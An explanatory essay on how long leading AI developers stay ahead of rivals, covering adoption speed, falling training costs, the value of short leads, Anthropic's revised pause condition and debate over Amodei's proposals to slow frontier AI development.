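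Even a product with many makers and falling prices may take decades to change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, because jobs, procedures and sometimes laws have to change before organisations can make full use of a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

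Electricity is the main historical example. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. If AI follows this pattern, a rival that catches up in three months may be competing for customers who will take ten years to work out how to use either model.

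One reply is that adoption can be slower than progress in AI and still be fast by historical standards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected it to take a while to spread through society, and so thought it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably consider even this forecast of adoption much too fast.

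The record for consumer goods falls between the two. The recent products in Golder and Tellis's study took six years to take off, and by 1980 household ownership was taking about seven years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum. Together, that makes roughly 13 years from first sale to wide ownership. A hospital or a bank could well take longer, because it may have to reorganise itself to use a new product, while a household that buys a microwave oven doesn't.

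A stronger reply is that AI doesn't have to spread widely to speed up its own development, because the companies that build it are among its keenest users. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If this continues, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and factories but wrong about AI laboratories, because capabilities could advance a long way while most of the economy is still learning to use older models.

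This reply also weakens the indirect argument from rival entry to timelines, because it doesn't depend on rivals. A developer can use its best model for research before anyone else matches it, or even before selling it.

### How cheaper training affects a lead

A model becomes cheaper to reproduce as chips and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this can help smaller developers without bringing them closer to the leader.

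They describe the performance of a model, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function f_h turns money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods.

Improvements in either function have two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect increases the performance that any given budget can buy, including the leader's.

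Pilz and colleagues cite figures we can use to estimate how fast training costs fall, though they don't attach numbers to their three imaginary developers. Chips for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together these cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year (2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9)). The actual cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

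Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller company spends $100 million and a group of academics spends $1 million. At first, training a model with some new ability, which Pilz and colleagues call Capability X, costs $1 billion.

| Years after the first model with Capability X | Cost of training one | Who can afford it | How many such models the large company's budget would buy |
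|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Large company | 1 |
| 2 | $79 million | Both companies | 13 |
| 4 | $6.2 million | Both companies | 160 |
| 6 | $0.5 million | Both companies and the academics | 2,000 |

The wait depends only on the ratio between the budgets and on how fast costs fall:

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(3.6)

A rival that spends half as much as the leader is six and a half months behind. A rival that spends a tenth as much is 22 months behind, and one that spends a thousandth as much is 5.4 years behind.

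Capability X therefore spreads to everyone, but the smaller company is always 22 months behind on the newest capabilities. If the large company doubles its spending every two years and the smaller one doesn't, a tenfold difference becomes twentyfold and the lag grows to 28 months. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers had been increasing their spending much faster than others.

The lags between real developers can be far shorter than this. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 93 days, using about an eighth as much computing power for training. If training methods had improved only as fast as they did in image recognition, better methods alone would have taken 27 months to reduce computing power by that much. Methods for training language models may improve faster, or DeepSeek may have learned from other developers' models, which the simple version of the theory doesn't allow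 for.

Pilz and colleagues discuss several factors that can shorten or lengthen an AI developer's lead. Developers can publish a model's parameters, which gives everyone the capability at once, or thieves can steal them. Secret methods lengthen the lead because they lower only the leader's costs. A performance ceiling helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves them very little and everyone eventually catches up.

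### Why a few months can matter

Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that the time before others can reproduce them is a chance to prepare. Suppose a company trains a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and software makers need three months to fix them. If the company is four months ahead, the software makers finish a month before anyone else has such a model. If the lead is only two months, attackers may have a month to exploit the remaining flaws. Some defences take much longer, and Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology even a better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make.

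A short lead is also valuable where only relative performance counts. In automated trading, a slightly faster program can take nearly all the profit from a small pricing error. The firm that owns it loses this advantage once a rival is faster, but keeps the profit it has already made.

The largest effect may come from AI that speeds up AI research. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. If the leader's research then doubled in speed while its rival's stayed the same, the leader would gain 28 points over the next year and the rival 14, widening the gap to 17.5 points. The rival would need 15 months to cover that distance at its old pace. This is the most extreme case, because rivals have AI assistants too. If both companies doubled their speed, the gap would stay at 3.5 points, and the rival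 could cover it in a month and a half instead of three months.

Coming first by a few months may not matter much to a company's survival. *Creating and Surviving in New Industries* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2004) found that firms that entered before the number of producers took off survived better than later ones, but that the order of entry among those early firms made no difference. Anthropic and OpenAI may both count as early entrants, whichever is currently ahead.

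### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Some safety commitments depend on the length of a developer's lead. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

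If a less careful company is one month behind, a two-month pause gives that company the lead and may leave the world no safer. But rivals now usually pass a record in about three months, so a developer could nearly always claim that its lead was too small to pause. And if every leading developer adopted the same condition, none of them would pause, even if they all wanted to. The publication Transformer titled its article about the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

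It is also hard to tell whether a lead is significant. The margin of error for a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about three points, which at 14 points a year is roughly two and a half months of progress, nearly as long as the typical lag. A developer also can't see what its rivals have trained but not released.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times reports. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is about half of a typical lead, so Anthropic was risking some of its position but probably not all of it. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

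### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. If a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

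A year or two is much longer than any current lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his second essay in November that American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six to twelve. Suppose the American lead is nine months. If the United States slows down by 18 months and China doesn't slow down, China ends up nine months ahead. If China also slows down, by 12 months, the United States keeps a three-month lead.

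This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would make the same progress whatever American ones did. If they rely heavily on copying, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and slow them too, so the lead would shrink less. If they mostly do parallel work, the lead would shrink by nearly as much as the simple subtraction implies. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. All three would help preserve a lead during a slowdown, though only the last two target copying.

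He also wants coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for the West to slow down without losing its dominance, but he doubts it will. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

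Others object that Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

The specific steps in Amodei's November essay would delay AI progress by much less than a year. He proposed a law that would stop developers from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones during its first 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's forecasting model, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the two milestones by about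 two and four weeks, respectively.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, and these figures are medians from very wide ranges. They suggest that delaying one part of the work can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay.

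Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a critical point, so the waits would delay progress by at most 84 days in total. He compares Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

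Lifland, too, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. How slowly they could go would then depend on the length of their lead.
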